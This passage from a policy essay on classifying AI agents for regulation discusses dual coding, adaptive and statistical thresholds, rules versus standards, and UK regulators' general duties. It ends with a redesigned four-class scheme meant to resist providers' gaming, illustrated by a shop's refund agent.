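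A regulator can test a new taxonomy by dual coding, which means classifying the same agents under both the old and new definitions. It should use descriptions that providers filed before the draft taxonomy came out, because builders can alter their agents or product descriptions as soon as they read it. This problem doesn't arise with death certificates, which stay the same when the International Classification of Diseases changes. The regulator can then estimate how much builders react by comparing the number of agents it expected in each class with the number it later finds. If it expected 300 agents in the strict class and found only 210, builders may have reduced the other 90 agents' authority or relabelled them, or the agents may not have found buyers. Dual coding can't show which of these happened, but it rules out the change in definitions as the cause.

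### Whether to keep fixed classes at all

All these repairs assume a scheme with classes. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed classes are no longer enough for AI agents. It proposes dimensional governance, in which organisations continuously track each system along several dimensions. The main ones are who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without human intervention, and how people share responsibility when something goes wrong.

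Their case rests on how much a system can change after it is classified. A hospital may introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser and keep it in that class while doctors gradually stop overriding it. An emergency dispatch system may start with people making most of the decisions. As the city uses it more, the system can do more in real time, and responsibility can spread among dispatchers, developers and city managers, without any formal change of class.

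Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital regularly measure how often its doctors override the system. Managers could then strengthen supervision as the rate approached a threshold, before anybody was harmed. The same measurement would suit the shop's refund agent, whose supervision also slackened over time. But if overrides fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, the agent might have improved or the clerk might have stopped reading. Planted claims could help the shop tell which had happened.

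A legal duty needs a threshold, even if the duty rises gradually from there. A shop has to know whether it must write a risk assessment, and a court has to decide whether the shop broke the law by not writing one.

Engin and Hand call categories essential for decisions and want to build them on measured dimensions, as doctors do when they set the threshold for "overweight" at a body mass index of 25 and for "obese" at 30. Lenders also score borrowers on a continuous scale, and may move the cutoff when the economy changes. Engin and Hand would keep the EU AI Act's risk tiers as a baseline and track systems within each tier. They also warn that changing thresholds too often would leave companies unsure of the rules.

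The disagreement is mostly about how often a regulator should measure agents and move boundaries. Engin and Hand make a good case for measuring agents repeatedly, because a class assigned once will go out of date. They are less convincing on moving boundaries. A lender that changes its cutoff bears much of the cost of a mistake, whereas a regulator that changes one imposes costs on other people, who will lobby it. Their article offers an argument with illustrations, not a trial, and they acknowledge that measuring a system's position on each dimension is still difficult.

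*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to make thresholds more exact. Levy and Perl object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require risk to be acceptable without quantifying what is acceptable. Aviation, by contrast, allows a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and that statistical tests then establish an upper bound on a system's actual failure rate. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, which has a much narrower task than most agents.

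If the authority allowed a shop's refund agent to make wrong decisions in at most 1 percent of cases, the shop would need about 300 random test cases without an error to be 95 percent confident that the agent complied (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 percent would pass this test about one time in 20. If its builder could repeat the test 20 times and submit only the best result, the agent would have a 63 percent chance of passing, so the authority would need to see every attempt.

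Legal scholars have a more general version of this dispute. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers fix the number in advance, while a ban on driving too fast is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was too fast. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, because each driver and each court doesn't have to work out what it requires. Kaplow concludes that rules make more sense for conduct that happens often, since lawmakers do the work once and many people benefit.

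By that reasoning, a regulator should write rules for ordinary refund agents, which thousands of shops use in much the same way, and rely on standards for unusual cases, such as rival firms' trading agents that disrupt a market together. A standard is also harder to game, because a shop can't escape a duty to supervise its agent adequately as easily as it can escape a rule by lowering its limit to $499. But a standard burdens honest shops that don't know what "adequate" means until something goes wrong, and large companies can afford better advice about it than small ones.

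A scheme can set exact boundaries and add a general ban on arrangements whose main purpose is to get around them. The EU AI Act's fines for deliberate misclassification work in a similar way. The file recording the reasons for a classification and the classes rejected would help a regulator prove that purpose.

British regulators already apply general duties to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the country's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the DRCF wrote to ministers about what regulators expect of firms that sell these agents. Both documents are on its website.

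The UK competition regulator, the CMA, applied the same approach when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. It said that companies must treat people fairly and give them clear information, and that these rules apply to agents "as to any other product or service" (CMA, 2026). On this view, a business remains just as responsible for how it treats customers when it gives its agent more autonomy. The shop would owe a customer the same fair treatment whether a clerk or the agent refused her a refund.

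The same forum has also described five levels of autonomy, from "tool" to "autonomous actor", according to the law firm Ashurst. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that companies have asked for rules tied to such levels. Under consumer law, a British shop gains nothing by claiming a lower level for its agent, because its basic duties don't depend on the level. But regulators that rely on general duties don't get a count of agents at each level, so they need another way to find out what businesses are using.

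### A four-class scheme, redesigned

Suppose a regulator starts with a scheme like this, in which providers classify themselves and put anything that doesn't fit into Class 1:

| Class | What the agent may do | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give advice | None |
| 2 | Act after a person approves | None |
| 3 | Act alone, up to $500 at a time | Keep logs |
| 4 | Act alone without that limit | Risk assessment, outside tests, incident reports |

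The refund agent belongs in Class 3. Its provider could move it to Class 2 with a human veneer, or split it so that an "advisory" part falls into Class 1. Even if it stays in Class 3, it can pay any number of refunds below the limit. The regulator could make the following changes:

| Change | Main cost | New gaming it invites | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 only if reviewers catch enough planted errors | Time spent on false cases | Obvious errors, or warnings to staff | One experiment with users of a coding agent |
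| Class 3 limit applies to the day's total, and checks increase with it | Running totals and later checks | Spreading payments over several accounts | Only calculated here |
| Class 4 for any large action that nobody can reverse | Strict duties for some harmless agents | A cancel button that nobody has time to use | ExxonMobil's reviewers weigh reversibility case by case |
| One class for all agents that affect the same payment | A map of connections | An employee who copies text between agents | ExxonMobil rates combined systems |
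| A separate leftover class with reason codes and a review trigger | A short form for each agent | Ticking "found little risk" every time | Cause-of-death coding, in a simpler form |
| Random audits in every class | Auditors, and disruption for honest firms | Changing settings before the auditor arrives | Lawsuits against hospitals, but not random audits of agents |
| A density test on reported scores | Scores from light-class agents | Stopping well below the boundary | Research in economics and medicine |
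| Dual classification at each revision | Assessing the same agents twice | Rewriting descriptions before the sample is drawn | Deaths in the United States and several other countries |

Some of the changes work against each other. If duties rise gradually, providers will adjust their scores slightly across the whole range instead of clustering at one point, and a density test will detect less even if the gaming continues. The test is more useful at the boundary between Class 3 and Class 4 if duties still rise sharply there. Reviewer records and planted claims also take time from the clerks whose workload the scheme is supposed to limit.

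A regulator that could make only two of these changes should probably choose random audits and a short entry for every agent that can spend money or change records. The density test, the leftover count and dual classification depend on those entries, and audits give providers a reason to fill them in truthfully. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has compared these changes on agents.

Suppose the shop sets a daily cap of $3,000 under the new scheme, which requires it to check 1 percent of refunds for each $1,000 in the cap. A clerk would then check 3 percent of refunds, or about two of the 60 made each day. If the man with the smashed lamp sent his photograph eleven times in one day, he would get at most six payments of $480 before the agent reached its cap. If he spread the claims over a month, the cap would not stop him, and the clerk's random checks would have only about a 28 percent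 chance of including any of them (1 − 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.28). To catch repeated claims like these, the shop would do better to have its software compare the photographs.
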